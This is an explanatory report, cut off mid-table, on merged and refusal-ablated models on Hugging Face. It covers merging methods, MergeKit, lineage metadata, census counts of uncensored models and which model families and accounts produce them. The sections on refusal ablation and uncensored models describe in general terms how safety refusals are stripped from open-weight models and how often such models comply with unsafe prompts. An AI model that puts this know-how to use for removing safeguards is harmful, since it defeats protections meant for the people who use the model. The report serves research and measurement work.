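# Merged and refusal-ablated models on open model hubs: how many there are, how widely they are used and how well their origins are recorded

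## What are merged and refusal-ablated models?

Merged models and refusal-ablated models are altered versions of language models that anyone can download. A language model consists mostly of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine the text it produces. Its developer sets them through training. When a developer publishes the weights, as Meta has done with Llama, Alibaba with Qwen, Mistral AI with Mistral and Google with Gemma, the model is called open-weight, and people can run it on their own machines and change it. Merging combines the weights of two or more models by arithmetic. Refusal ablation edits the weights of one model so that it refuses far fewer requests. Both methods skip training, the expensive part of making a model, so hobbyists can use them.

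A derivative is a published model made from the weights of one or more earlier models, which are called its base models, or parents. Researchers also use "base model" for a model fresh from pretraining, the first long round of training on general text, but here the term always means a parent. The most familiar derivative is the fine-tune, made by training the parent further on a smaller and more specific set of texts. A derivative can itself become a parent, so models form family trees. A model's lineage is the chain of parents and modifications that led to it.

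### Pages, cards and parents

The main place to publish derivatives is the Hub, the company Hugging Face's website. Each model there has a repository, which is one page with its files, and most studies of derivatives count repositories. A repository may include a model card. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, part of the site's documentation, the card is a text file with a block of metadata at the top, which the Hub uses for filters and links, and a description for human readers underneath. The description should cover the model's intended uses and limits, training method, training data and test results. Hugging Face's *Building a model card*, a guide for uploaders, recommends filling in as many sections as possible but does not require a card for publishing.

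For anyone tracing lineage, the important line of metadata is the base_model field, in which the uploader names the parent or, for a merge, lists several parents. The entry is optional and unverified. The Hub sorts the link between a model and its parent into one of four relation types:

- "finetune", for a parent that somebody trained further;
- "adapter", for a small file of extra weights that works only together with its parent;
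- "quantized", for a copy of the parent at lower numerical precision;
- "merge", for a combination of several parents.

People make quantized copies of models to save memory. A model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per weight and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, which fits on many laptops. Rounding the weights makes the copy answer slightly differently from the original, but that is not the purpose.

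Two details of this system matter for every figure that researchers draw from it. First, according to Hugging Face, the Hub infers the relation type unless the uploader sets it by hand, so a "merge" label in a dataset may come from either the uploader or the site's inference. Second, none of the four relation types is specifically for models whose weights were edited without training. A refusal-ablated model with one parent will most likely be listed under "finetune", alongside models that were trained. To find ablated models, researchers have to search names, descriptions and tags, and uploaders can make up any tag they like.

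### From averaging to task arithmetic

The simplest merge is a weighted average. Take two models with the same layout, go through them position by position, and at each position average the two numbers. With parents $W_1, W_2, \ldots$ and mixing weights $w_1, w_2, \ldots$ that add up to 1, the merged model is

$$W = \sum_i w_i W_i$$

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) showed in *Model soups* that averaging the weights of several fine-tuned models can produce a working model. They fine-tuned one image-recognition model 72 times with different training settings and averaged the weights. The average of all 72 scored 79.97% on ImageNet, a standard image-labelling test, slightly below the best single model at 80.38%. When they instead added models one at a time and kept only those that did not lower accuracy on held-out images, the average reached 81.03%. Running the averaged model takes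 no more computation than running any one of the original models, whereas running all 72 and pooling their answers takes 72 times as much.

Averaging has a drawback when the parents have learned different things. If one parent learned to write code and the other to answer medical questions, a half-and-half average keeps only half of what each training run changed. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, proposed working with the changes themselves. They subtract the weights of the common starting model from those of the fine-tune and call the difference a task vector. Task vectors can then be scaled, added together and put back on top of the starting model. With $B$ for the common starting model and a separate mixing weight for each parent, as Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, write it in their survey of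 the field, the formula is

$$W = B + \sum_i w_i (W_i - B)$$

A toy model with three weights shows the difference. Real models have billions, but the sum is the same at each position.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model $B$ | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Parent 1 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Parent 2 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Change in parent 1 | +0.4 | 0 | +0.3 |
| Change in parent 2 | 0 | +0.6 | −0.1 |
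| Merge with $w_1 = w_2 = 0.5$ | 1.2 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| Merge with $w_1 = w_2 = 1$ | 1.4 | 2.6 | 3.2 |

With mixing weights of 0.5, the merge is the plain average of the two parents, because $B$ cancels out of the formula whenever the mixing weights add up to 1. With mixing weights of 1, the merge keeps all of parent 1's change to the first weight and all of parent 2's change to the second. One parent raised the third weight and the other lowered it, so the merged value falls between theirs.

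How much of its parents' abilities a merged model keeps depends on how often their weight changes conflict. Ilharco and colleagues added pairs of task vectors from eight image-recognition tasks and found that the combined model kept, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of the separate fine-tuned models. With all eight added together, the best model kept 91.2%. In a test close to what Hub users do now, they searched the Hub for models compatible with their own fine-tunes of T5, a Google language model, found 427, and tested whether adding a task vector from one of them would help. With the best candidate for each of four text-classification tasks, the average score rose from 78.1 to 78.6.

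Later methods mostly try to limit collisions. Three names turn up constantly in model titles and recipes:

- SLERP, short for spherical linear interpolation, blends two models along an arc instead of a straight line, because a straight average of two dissimilar sets of weights tends to shrink them.
- TIES, which Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, introduced, discards the smallest changes, picks the direction with the larger total movement at each position, and averages only the changes that go that way.
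- DARE, from Yu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, deletes a random share $p$ of each parent's changes and multiplies the remaining ones by $1/(1-p)$ to make up for the loss, before some other method does the merging.

In the toy example TIES would drop parent 2's −0.1 and set the third weight to 3.3.

In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) tested whether the refinements help with the sort of models people actually find on the Hub. They took four Llama and Qwen models, collected twelve public fine-tunes of each, and merged random subsets of two to twelve. Of the six methods they compared, only plain task arithmetic reliably beat the starting model, generally by less than 1% averaged over 16 tests. TIES stayed close to the starting model's score. Earlier papers had reported larger benefits,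 but mostly from merging specialists whose tasks were more clearly separate than those of randomly chosen public fine-tunes. Merging takes little compute, but on this evidence a merge is usually not much better than the model its parents started from.

### Why the parents must be related

All of these methods combine the parents' weights position by position, so the parents normally need the same architecture, with the same number, sizes and arrangement of layers. For example, a 7-billion-weight model and a 14-billion-weight model can't be averaged this way because their weights don't have matching positions.

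Models with matching shapes can still merge badly, because the units inside a layer have no natural order. Swapping two units, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, changes the order of the network's weights but not what it computes. Song and Zheng count $(n!)^L$ such equivalent arrangements for a network with $L$ hidden layers of $n$ units each. Two models trained separately from scratch will have their units in unrelated orders, so averaging them mixes parts that do different jobs. Models fine-tuned from the same starting model keep its order, which is why most merges combine such models.

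Siblings also lie close together. Song and Zheng quote a standard bound on how much worse an even average of two trained models can be than its parents, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's error and $K$ measures how sharply that error can curve:

$$\mathcal{L}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}(W_1 + W_2)\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mathcal{L}(W_1) + \mathcal{L}(W_2)\right) \le \tfrac{K}{8}\,\|W_1 - W_2\|^2$$

The possible damage grows with the square of the distance between the parents. That distance is small for ordinary fine-tunes. Yu and colleagues found that fine-tuning usually changes a weight by no more than 0.002. Continued pretraining on a large new body of text can change weights by about 0.03, and DARE stops working when the changes are that large.

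*Rethinking Heterogeneous LLM Merging* (Fan, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes an exception to the rule that merged models share an architecture. The researchers padded a 14-billion-weight Qwen model to the shape of its 32-billion-weight relative, then averaged the two. The parents scored 0.704 and 0.742 across 16 tests, and the best merge scored 0.753. But in the mixes they searched, one parent contributed only 2% or 4%, and near-equal mixes often collapsed. They also kept whichever setting scored best, so some of the one-point gain could be luck. It still looks safe to assume that the parents of merges on the Hub share an architecture and an ancestor.

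### MergeKit

MergeKit, a free program from the company Arcee, turned merging from a research technique into a routine job. Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues (2024) explain in *Arcee's MergeKit* that it loads only the blocks of weights the current step needs, so a large model never has to fit in memory all at once. A laptop with no graphics processor can therefore do the work. According to the software's own page, Arcee's *mergekit*, it can run on an ordinary processor alone or, for more speed, on a graphics card with as little as 8 gigabytes of memory.

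The user describes the merge in a short text file, called a recipe, and doesn't need to write code. The recipe lists the parent models, the method and the mixing weights, and people copy and adapt one another's recipes. Arcee also built a web version, hosted on Hugging Face, in which the user uploads a recipe and chooses a name, and the tool puts the finished merge in a new repository. By 2024 people had made thousands of models with the program.

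Goddard and colleagues merged Meditron-7B, a version of Llama 2 with extensive further pretraining on medical texts, with Meta's chat version of Llama 2. The SLERP merge slightly outscored the better of its two parents on questions from the US medical licensing exam (39.2, against 38.4 for Meditron and 35.9 for the chat model) and on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (48.0, against 33.1 and 46.4). The merge that used DARE with TIES scored lowest of the four methods on all six tests. It also scored below Meditron on the licensing exam, although Goddard and colleagues write that every merge beat Meditron on medical questions. This result is consistent with the warning from Yu and colleagues about models with a lot of extra pretraining.

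Some features of MergeKit complicate record-keeping. It writes a basic model card for each merge, and Arcee tells users that they may upload it unchanged, so the existence of a card does not show that a person documented anything. MergeKit can also run merges in several stages, using the output of one as the input of the next, and the intermediate models may never get their own pages. Its "passthrough" method copies whole layers from different models and stacks them into a deeper one. Users call the results frankenmerges, and Goliath-120b is a well-known example. The method does no averaging, so frankenmerges fall outside a strict definition of a merge as an arithmetic combination, but they are made with the same tool as other merges, and studies that rely on the Hub's labels are likely to count them together.

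### Refusal ablation and the overlapping groups

Developers usually train chat models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with a crime. Research in 2024 linked these refusals to a single direction in a model's internal activity, meaning one pattern across the numbers the model computes while processing a request. Editing the model's weights can suppress that pattern, and with it most refusals, without retraining. The makers of models edited this way call them "abliterated".

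Refusal-ablated models belong to a wider class, uncensored models, which covers every derivative whose maker removed refusals, by whatever method. Fine-tuning on conversations without refusals is another way to get there, and so is merging with a model that is already uncensored. The classes overlap without matching:

- A merge need not be uncensored. The Meditron merge above has nothing to do with refusals.
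- An uncensored model need not be ablated, since its maker may have fine-tuned it.
- A quantized copy is neither a new merge nor a new edit. It repackages a model that already exists, whichever kind that was.

The counts of merges and uncensored models therefore cannot simply be added together, and either count can grow a great deal when people repackage the same few models.

### One model through four pages

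Suppose a developer publishes Larch-8B, a chat model that refuses some requests. A hobbyist edits its weights to suppress the refusals and publishes Larch-8B-abliterated. A second hobbyist wants better prose, so they merge that model in equal parts with Larch-8B-Story, somebody's fine-tune on fiction, to make Nightlark-8B. A third account shrinks Nightlark-8B by quantizing its weights to 4 bits so that it runs on laptops, and uploads it as Nightlark-8B-GGUF, named after a common file format for quantized models.

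| Page | What happened to the weights | base_model field could list | Relation type | Left to the card's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larch-8B | The developer trained them | Nothing | None | Training data, intended uses, test results |
| Larch-8B-abliterated | An edit suppressed refusals | Larch-8B | "finetune", for want of a better one | That this was an edit, and how refusals changed |
| Nightlark-8B | Half-and-half merge | Larch-8B-abliterated and Larch-8B-Story | "merge" | The recipe: method, mixing weights, common ancestor |
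| Nightlark-8B-GGUF | Rounding to 4 bits | Nightlark-8B | "quantized" | The precision, and any loss of quality |

If every uploader fills in the base_model field, a reader can get from the last page to the first in three steps, but no single page shows the whole lineage. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* advises uploaders to put quantized versions in a separate repository and link them through base_model. The fourth uploader can follow this advice and still publish a page without the word "abliterated".

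The merge step can also lead to a wrong record, because MergeKit recipes and the Hub use the name base_model for different things. In a recipe, it means the model to subtract, the $B$ of the formula, which for Nightlark would be Larch-8B. On the Hub, it should list the two parents. An uploader who copies the line from the recipe to the Hub would record Nightlark as a child of Larch-8B and leave out the ablated parent.

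In the merge formula, the hobbyist's edit is one more set of changes to Larch-8B, and a mixing weight of 0.5 halves it. The halved edit might remove most refusals or only some, and somebody would have to test Nightlark to find out. Whether Nightlark counts as an uncensored model therefore depends on whether models are classified by ancestry, by the uploader's description or by behaviour.

The accounts also have different roles. The first hobbyist is a producer, an account that makes an uncensored model, and so is the second if Nightlark counts as uncensored. The third is a redistributor, an account that repackages models made by others. Counting the fiction fine-tune, the family now has five repositories. Searching the names for "abliterated" finds one of them, and tracing the ablated model's descendants finds two more.

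## How many of them are there?

Three research teams have counted the uncensored models on Hugging Face, finding 8,608, 11,598 and 12,360 repositories. A large part of each total consists of compressed copies of a few thousand models. Less direct evidence suggests that there are more than 10,000 merges, most of which are not uncensored. Whether "tens of thousands" is a fair description depends on which group is meant and whether copies count.

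### Three counts of uncensored models

The simplest of the three counts is a keyword search. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) searched for repositories whose names, tags or model cards contained terms such as "uncensored", "jailbreak", "unsafe", "unlock", "roleplay" and the stem "abliterat". Sokhansanj then used a set of rules to remove image generators, classifiers and anything else that was not a text-generating language model, but kept the unclear cases. On 9 September 2025 this left 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts.

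The rules checked what kind of model a repository held, but not whether anyone had removed its refusals. The list could therefore include a story-writing model with "roleplay" on its card, or a model whose card promised to "unlock" better reasoning, even if it refused everything its parent refused. Sokhansanj tested 20 of the models on 50 prompts, nearly all plain unsafe requests. On average, the 20 models complied with 80.0%, compared with 19.2% for five unmodified models. But Sokhansanj chose the 20 by looking for signs of modification and then favouring large and recent models. The test therefore confirms that the list contains uncensored models, but it can't be used to estimate what share of the 8,608 they make up.

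*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected 17,104 language models, with data up to 1 July 2025, and its classifier labelled 11,598 of them as uncensored. Most of the models came from searching the Hub for 15 terms such as "uncensored", "NSFW" (not safe for work) and "lewd". Others turned up under 41 well-known model names, came from a directory of uncensored models, or ran behind web applications. The team linked all of them to their parent models and training datasets in a graph, and trained the classifier to use those links as well as each model's own description. The links can supply information that the description leaves out. The card for ToxicHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, for example, doesn't mention safeguards, but the model's metadata names a training dataset full of toxic text.

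Lin and colleagues did more than the other teams to check their labels. On 2,436 models with known labels, their classifier was right 98.85% of the time, compared with 74% for plain keyword matching. The task was rather easy, though, because half of the models were listed as uncensored in a directory or described that way by their uploader, and the other half came from companies and other organisations and had descriptions that mentioned safety training. The set left out hobbyists' fine-tunes with no statement either way, which are the sort of models that are most important to classify correctly in a census.

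They also ran 106 models on 55 harmful prompts. They drew 12 uncensored models at random for each of four ways of making them, and added those models' parents. The classifier had labelled 84 of the 106 as uncensored, and the team reports that all 84 labels were correct. Those models answered 69% of the prompts without a refusal phrase, compared with 23% for the other 22. This is fairly good evidence that the label reflects how models behave. It is weaker evidence for the total count, because the 12 compressed copies in the sample represent 8,647 in the census, and because the team reports averages without setting a pass mark for each model.

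*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a report by the AI security company 10a Labs, gives the latest count: 12,360 repositories uploaded between January 2024 and early March 2026. The company searched with 55 terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and went through everything that 15 prolific makers had uploaded, which produced 17,727 candidates. OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted each one as an original, a compressed copy, a merge, a harmful dataset or a false positive, and rejected 30.3% as false positives. The company acknowledges that it used a single GPT-5 pass, did not compare the labels with human judgements, and did not measure how many repositories GPT-5 wrongly accepted or rejected.

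| | Sokhansanj | Lin and colleagues | 10a Labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | Up to 9 September 2025 | Up to 1 July 2025 | January 2024 to early March 2026 |
| Candidates | Keyword matches | 17,104 | 17,727 |
| How the team decided what was uncensored | The keyword match itself | Classifier using descriptions and lineage | One pass by GPT-5 |
| Total | 8,608 | 11,598 | 12,360, including 178 datasets |
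| Check on the labels | None for the list as a whole; 20 chosen models tested | Cross-validation, and 106 models tested | None |

### Why the totals disagree

Sokhansanj's total is about 3,000 lower than the one from Lin and colleagues, although it is two months later, so the three totals cannot be read as a single growth curve.

Part of the disagreement is about what "uncensored" means. Lin and colleagues count any model without working safeguards, including models that never had any. Their list therefore contains GPT-J and GPT-Neo, early models from the research group EleutherAI, and Mistral-7B-v0.1, which Mistral AI released without moderation. These are ordinary starting points for other people's work, and several are among the most downloaded entries in the census. 10a Labs counts a model as an original only if somebody intentionally changed its safety behaviour, which should exclude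 such releases.

The periods differ too. 10a Labs leaves out everything from before January 2024, although Lin and colleagues see the number of new uncensored models rising from April 2023. The Lin census dates the first 36 uncensored models, including GPT-J, to 2 March 2022, but these models were already on the Hub by then. According to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025), the Hub began recording upload dates on that day and gave the same date to every older model.

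The two censuses also use different search terms. Sokhansanj's published list has "roleplay" but not "NSFW" or "lewd", so a model whose uploader used only the last two words would appear in one census and not the other. This could affect many repositories, since Lin and colleagues found words pointing to NSFW role-play in the metadata of 3,446 of the models in their census.

False positives probably matter as much as any of this. Lin and colleagues discarded 32% of their candidates and 10a Labs discarded 30%, while Sokhansanj had no comparable step. If a similar share of Sokhansanj's 8,608 were false positives, about 6,000 would remain. This is only a guess, because the three teams searched differently and a narrower list of search terms might return fewer false positives.

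All three teams will also have missed models. In the invented Larch family from the previous section, a search would find Larch-8B-abliterated by its name. It would probably also find Nightlark-8B if the card lists the ablated parent. Nightlark-8B-GGUF could easily be missed, because it names only Nightlark as its parent. Lin and colleagues' graph would help to label that copy correctly only if their search had already collected it, because the graph covers only the 17,104 candidates. The same search could wrongly include Larch-8B-Story, the fiction fine-tune, if its card said "roleplay". So the counts both leave out models and include wrong ones, and nobody has measured which error is larger.

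### From repositories to models

Compressed copies are easier to deal with, because two of the teams counted them separately. 10a Labs' total breaks down as

$$12{,}360 = 3{,}471 \text{ originals} + 8{,}164 \text{ copies} + 547 \text{ merges} + 178 \text{ datasets}$$

Excluding the datasets, there are 12,182 model repositories. Removing the copies leaves 4,018, and removing merges as well leaves 3,471.

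Lin and colleagues identified 8,647 compressed models, nearly all of which were quantized. These make up about three quarters of their total. The other 2,951 include most or all of the 744 merges, 1,620 trained or fine-tuned models, and 548 refusal-ablated models. These categories overlap slightly, and the team could not determine how 230 models were made.

Sokhansanj did not separate originals from copies, but at least 4,609 of the repositories contain GGUF files, which are usually quantized. At most 3,999 have no GGUF files, and some of those are copies in other formats. Some of the GGUF repositories may be originals, since a maker can release a new model directly as GGUF.

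The two remainders, 2,951 and 4,018, cover different populations, so the difference between them does not measure eight months of growth. The first includes models from 2022 and earlier, as well as models that never had safeguards, while the second starts in 2024 and should contain only deliberate modifications. A fairer comparison takes both at the same date and leaves out merges. 10a Labs reports about 89 new originals a month for the period before November 2025, which implies about 1,600 between January 2024 and July 2025. Lin and colleagues found about 2,200 up to the same date. A gap of 600 is about what one would expect given their longer period and looser definition. By March 2026 the 10a Labs figure had more than doubled.

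The merge counts agree less closely. 10a Labs counted 547 uncensored merges, while Lin and colleagues counted 744, although the 10a Labs data run eight months longer. Some of the difference must come from the later starting date of the 10a Labs data. GPT-5 could also assign only one category to each repository, so it may have classified some merges as originals when the model card featured the missing refusals more prominently than the merge recipe.

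These remainders are not exact counts of distinct models, because the teams worked from names, cards and tags and did not compare the weights. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) points out that model hubs contain many exact duplicates, because people download a popular model and upload it again unchanged. Two "originals" can therefore be the same model. But a single repository can also hold several quantized versions of a model, each with different weights. If a model and its quantized copies count as one, the best available estimate for early 2026 is three to four thousand distinct uncensored models. The total would reach tens of thousands only if the searches missed far more models than they found.

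There are more than ten thousand repositories, but "tens of thousands" was still an exaggeration in March 2026. The operator of an online catalogue of ablated models gave a higher figure in September 2026, of more than 15,000 models from over 3,600 authors. The operator's count is broad because the catalogue lists every quantization separately and includes repackaged models and some fine-tunes.

The catalogue's figure of 15,000 is believable as a count of repositories. 10a Labs found roughly 1,000 uploads a month in early 2026, and six more months at that rate would bring its total for all methods of uncensoring to around 18,000. The catalogue's figure includes compressed copies, but the Lin census's count of 548 ablated models excludes them, so comparing the two doesn't show that ablation grew 27-fold in 14 months.

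### Merges of every kind

No census like these exists for merges, and counting tags is an unreliable substitute. A merge made with MergeKit's web tool usually carries recognisable tags. For example, mergekit-community's *mergekit-slerp-eundxnq*, which a bot uploaded, is tagged "mergekit" and "Merge". But uploaders can leave such tags off, and someone who quantizes a merge can keep them, which makes the copy look like another merge.

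Counting models by their tags can change the total a great deal. Hugging Face (2026) counts more than 113,000 models derived from the Qwen family, or more than 200,000 if every model tagged Qwen is included.

The Hub's relation types are not a safe substitute. *hf derivatives monthly*, a dataset on the Hub, breaks down the derivatives of 20 organisations' models by type, and its column for merges contains only zeros. That can't be right, because the account mergekit-community, which collects merges made with the web tool, has one called Qwen2.5-14B-ties-1M, and Qwen is the first organisation in the table. In the largest rows the other columns add up to the total, so the merges are either missing or filed under another type.

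Two large mapping projects offer better evidence, though both describe merges in relative terms. Laufer and colleagues collected metadata on 1.86 million models in 2025. They found 191,072 links from a fine-tune to its parent and described merges as considerably rarer than the other kinds of derivative, which suggests that there are well under 191,000 merges. Horwitz and colleagues mapped part of the Hub when it had about 1.5 million models and reported that merging was about 35 times more common among language models than among vision models.

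The map that Horwitz and colleagues drew also allows a rough estimate of the number. It shows about 63,000 models in 28 separate families, with more than 65,000 links from parents to children. If every model had one parent, apart from the founders of each family, there would be fewer links than models. The surplus has to come from models with several parents, and those are mostly merges. With $N$ models, $E$ links and $R$ founders,

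$$\text{extra links} = E - (N - R)$$

Each family has at least one founder, so $R$ is at least 28 and there are at least about 2,000 extra links. A merge of two parents adds one extra link, so if all merges had two parents, the map would contain about 2,000 of them, or 3% of its models.

To estimate the number of merges on the whole Hub, one can apply the map's 3% to all the models that named a parent. Horwitz and colleagues report that fewer than 30% did, and they analysed over 400,000 documented relationships, so there were probably between 400,000 and 450,000 such models. That gives around 13,000 merges in the first half of 2025.

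This estimate could easily be off by a factor of two. Some merges have five or six parents, and the extra links they add would make the true number lower. Families with more than one founder would make it higher, and they are likely to be common, since merging joins one founder's descendants to another's. The map also shows the most downloaded models, and merges may be more or less frequent among these than elsewhere. The estimate leaves out merges without recorded parents, though there may be few of them, because the popular merging programs write the parents into the card. The atlas data should allow a better count. One copy on the Hub, *Charting and Navigating Hugging Face's Model Atlas*, has a relation entry for each model, but the column contains 11 different values where the Hub recognises four, so anyone counting would first have to decide which of them mean "merge".

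The little other evidence available is consistent with a total of about 13,000 merges. That would be about 7% of the number of fine-tuning links that Laufer and colleagues found, which fits the description of merges as "considerably rarer". The total is also large enough to accommodate large individual collections, such as the 1,292-item collection called "Merges" linked from the page of one merge, *TheTop 7B DPO S2 v0.2*. The 744 uncensored merges that Lin and colleagues found would be about 6% of the total, consistent with the view that most merges have nothing to do with refusals.

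Tens of thousands of merges is a plausible estimate for 2026, but nobody has verified it. The Hub has roughly doubled since Horwitz and colleagues mapped it. If the number of merges has grown at the same rate, which it may not have, there are now about 25,000. Counting quantized copies of merges would make the number of repositories higher.

### The share of the Hub

Hugging Face reports that the Hub grew to more than 2 million public models during 2025, and Sokhansanj gives the same figure for 9 September of that year. According to Horwitz and colleagues, users upload over 100,000 new models a month. At that rate, the Hub would have had about 2.6 million models in March 2026 and about 3 million in July.

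| What is counted | Number | Models on the Hub at the time | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncensored repositories, Lin and colleagues | 11,598 | 1.86 million | 0.6% |
| Uncensored repositories, Sokhansanj | 8,608 | 2 million | 0.4% |
| Uncensored repositories, 10a Labs, without datasets | 12,182 | About 2.6 million | 0.5% |
| The same, without compressed copies | 4,018 | About 2.6 million | 0.15% |
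| Merges, estimated from the atlas | About 13,000 | 1.5 million | 0.9% |

Lin and colleagues compare their total with "over 700K LLMs", which would make the share 1.7%. But that Hub figure is from June 2024, a year before their data end, and the Hub more than doubled in size in between.

The shares in the table are low partly because the Hub also hosts image, speech and many other kinds of model, which the three censuses exclude. In the part of the Hub that Horwitz and colleagues mapped, the main family of language models made up almost a third of all models. If that holds for the whole Hub, uncensored repositories are around 1.5% of its language models.

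## Which base models are modified, and by whom?

Most uncensored models on Hugging Face are based on two families, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, each with about 30% of the repositories. Google's Gemma and Mistral AI's models account for roughly a tenth each. Llama was far ahead until 2025, when Qwen caught up. More than a thousand accounts have made uncensored models, but most have made only one. Output jumped at the end of 2025, just after the release of a program that automates the removal of refusals.

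### Llama and Qwen are about level

The 30% figures take some working out, because 10a Labs reports percentages within percentages. The company traced 57% of the uncensored models to Western developers and 38% to Chinese ones. Another 1% came from other countries, and 4% had no identifiable origin. Llama makes up 52% of the Western group and Qwen 80% of the Chinese group, so their overall shares are

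$$\text{Llama: } 0.52 \times 57\% \approx 29.6\% \qquad \text{Qwen: } 0.80 \times 38\% \approx 30.4\%$$

The difference is too small to mean anything, since the inputs are rounded and the models of unknown origin could easily reverse it. The same calculation gives Gemma about 10% and Mistral about 9%.

The other two censuses give quite different shares. The column for Lin and colleagues covers only the 5,294 models that came with a configuration file, which describes how the network is laid out.

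| Family | Sokhansanj, up to February 2025 | Sokhansanj, March to September 2025 | Lin and colleagues, up to July 2025 | 10a Labs, January 2024 to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 65.7% | 45.0% | 53% | About 30% |
| Qwen | 16.6% | 32.1% | 10% (Qwen2 layout only) | About 30% |
| Gemma | 4.2% | 11.9% | Not reported | About 10% |
| Mistral | 3.7% | 3.3% | 22% | About 9% |
| Phi (Microsoft) | 3.5% | 1.4% | Not reported | Not reported |

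Every census shows Llama as the largest family until at least mid-2025. Its share varies between censuses, and Mistral's varies even more, with the figure in one column six times that in another.

People mostly modify small models, whatever the model family. 10a Labs found that 41% of the repositories hold models with 3 to 8 billion weights. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, the most common size, with about 1,750 repositories, is 8.1 billion weights, which is small enough to fit on a good gaming graphics card.

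### When "llama" does not mean Llama

Sokhansanj's Llama count is probably too high. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* says the census assigned models to families using repository names, tags and configuration fields, including the architecture field. But a developer can train a new model from scratch with Llama's architecture. For example, the configuration file for Yi, from the Chinese company 01.AI, reads "llama", even though none of the model's weights come from Meta.

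The published counts suggest that repositories were classified mostly by the architecture field in their configuration files. Sokhansanj's chart of model versions has separate entries for Qwen-2 (1,096 repositories) and Qwen-3 (429) but only one for "LLaMA" (4,386), although Meta has released several generations. Configuration files also label each Qwen generation differently but use "llama" for both Llama 2 and Llama 3.

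This would also explain the missing Mistral models. More than half of Sokhansanj's repositories contain GGUF files, and llama.cpp, the program the format was made for, has long stored Mistral models under the architecture name "llama" because the two layouts are nearly identical. A census based on that label will count a compressed Mistral model as a Llama model. Lin and colleagues used ordinary configuration files, which label Mistral models separately, and found far more of them.

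We can estimate the size of the error from the ratio of Llama to Mistral repositories. Sokhansanj counts 4,409 Llama repositories and 272 Mistral ones, a ratio of 16 to 1, compared with 3.5 to 1 in the 10a Labs data and 2.4 to 1 in the data from Lin and colleagues. Splitting the same 4,681 repositories in either of those proportions would lower Sokhansanj's Llama count by roughly 800 to 1,100, and Llama's share over the whole period would be 43% to 47% instead of 57%. Reassigning Yi and similar models would lower that share further. Dates probably explain some of the remaining gap with 10a Labs' 30%, since Sokhansanj's data include 2023, when there were few Qwen models to modify, and stop six months earlier than 10a Labs' data.

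This correction moves repositories from Llama to Mistral without changing the number of Qwen repositories or the total, so Qwen's share still nearly doubles, from 16.6% to 32.1%. The fall in Llama's share is less certain, because compressed Mistral models may have been more common in the earlier period and so inflated the earlier Llama figure more than the later one.

### The shift towards Chinese models

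10a Labs found that models of Chinese origin made up 1% of new uncensored repositories in the first quarter of 2024 and 55% in the second quarter of 2025. Their share has since ranged from 43% to 51%. These figures exclude 777 repositories whose origin the company could not determine.

Sokhansanj's data suggest a lower share for Chinese models. From March to September 2025, Qwen had 32.1% and all the families too small to list had a combined 6.3%, so Chinese models could not have exceeded about 38% unless the census counted some of them as Llama. It did count any Yi models it found that way, but closing the gap would take many of them. Differences in how the two studies searched may explain more of the gap, since 10a Labs included Chinese terms and its sweep of 15 prolific makers tilts the sample towards the base models they prefer.

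One account, huihui-ai, made 192 originals, 61% of them from Chinese models, and other accounts turned these into about 1,800 compressed copies. If the copies have the same mix as the originals, about 1,200 repositories of Chinese origin come from this producer's work, a quarter of the Chinese-origin repositories in the census. Without this producer's work, the overall Chinese share would be about 34% instead of 38%, so the shift does not depend on it.

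Sokhansanj attributes Qwen's growth to its multilingual ability and good documentation, and Gemma's to the range of sizes that Google offers. 10a Labs argues more simply that producers use whatever models are widely available, and that Qwen became one of them. In support, the company notes that other top producers still work mainly on Western models, which make up 83% of MuXodious's choices and 69% of DavidAU's. But those figures would look the same if each producer had a settled preference, so they are weak evidence against preference. A better test would compare Qwen's share of uncensored models with its share of all new derivatives, quarter by quarter. Availability still seems the most likely explanation, if only because it doesn't depend on anything specific to refusals.

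Changes in share can also mislead when the total is growing. Modified Phi models accounted for 158 repositories in the two years or so before March 2025 and 44 in the six months after, which is six or seven a month in both periods. Their share fell from 3.5% to 1.4% because the total grew. Sokhansanj calls this a sharp decline and suggests that Phi's training makes its refusals harder to remove, but none of the 20 modified models Sokhansanj tested was a Phi model, so there is no direct evidence for this. Llama's share fell by a third, even though its modified versions were appearing at almost twice their earlier average rate.

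### Which families merges use

Uncensored merges draw mostly on Llama and Mistral, according to 10a Labs, even though Qwen has caught up with Llama overall. Since the parents are usually siblings, the choice depends on how many siblings are on offer. A starting model with $n$ fine-tunes gives

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

possible pairs, and doubling the number of fine-tunes roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Llama 2 and Mistral 7B both came out in 2023 and had a long time to accumulate fine-tunes, which probably gives older families an advantage in merging that they no longer have in ablation. Ablation needs only one parent, and a producer can start on a new model the day it appears.

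One of the merges that Lin and colleagues describe, llama-2-16b-nastychat, combines Meta's 13-billion-weight chat version of Llama 2 with MLewd-L2-13B, an uncensored model of the same size and family. If its name is accurate, the merge has 16 billion weights, more than either parent, so it must be a frankenmerge. Another, SwallowMaid-8B-L3-SPPO-abliterated, combines six models in three stages, and only two of them were uncensored. Both examples come from the census of uncensored models, and ordinary merges, which are much more numerous, may have a different mix of families.

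### The producers

10a Labs found at least 1,055 accounts that had made an uncensored model. Of these, 61% had published only one, while 22 accounts had made 31% of all the original uncensored models. By subtraction, the remaining accounts made about half.

| Group | Accounts | Originals per account | Share of all originals |
|---|---|---|---|
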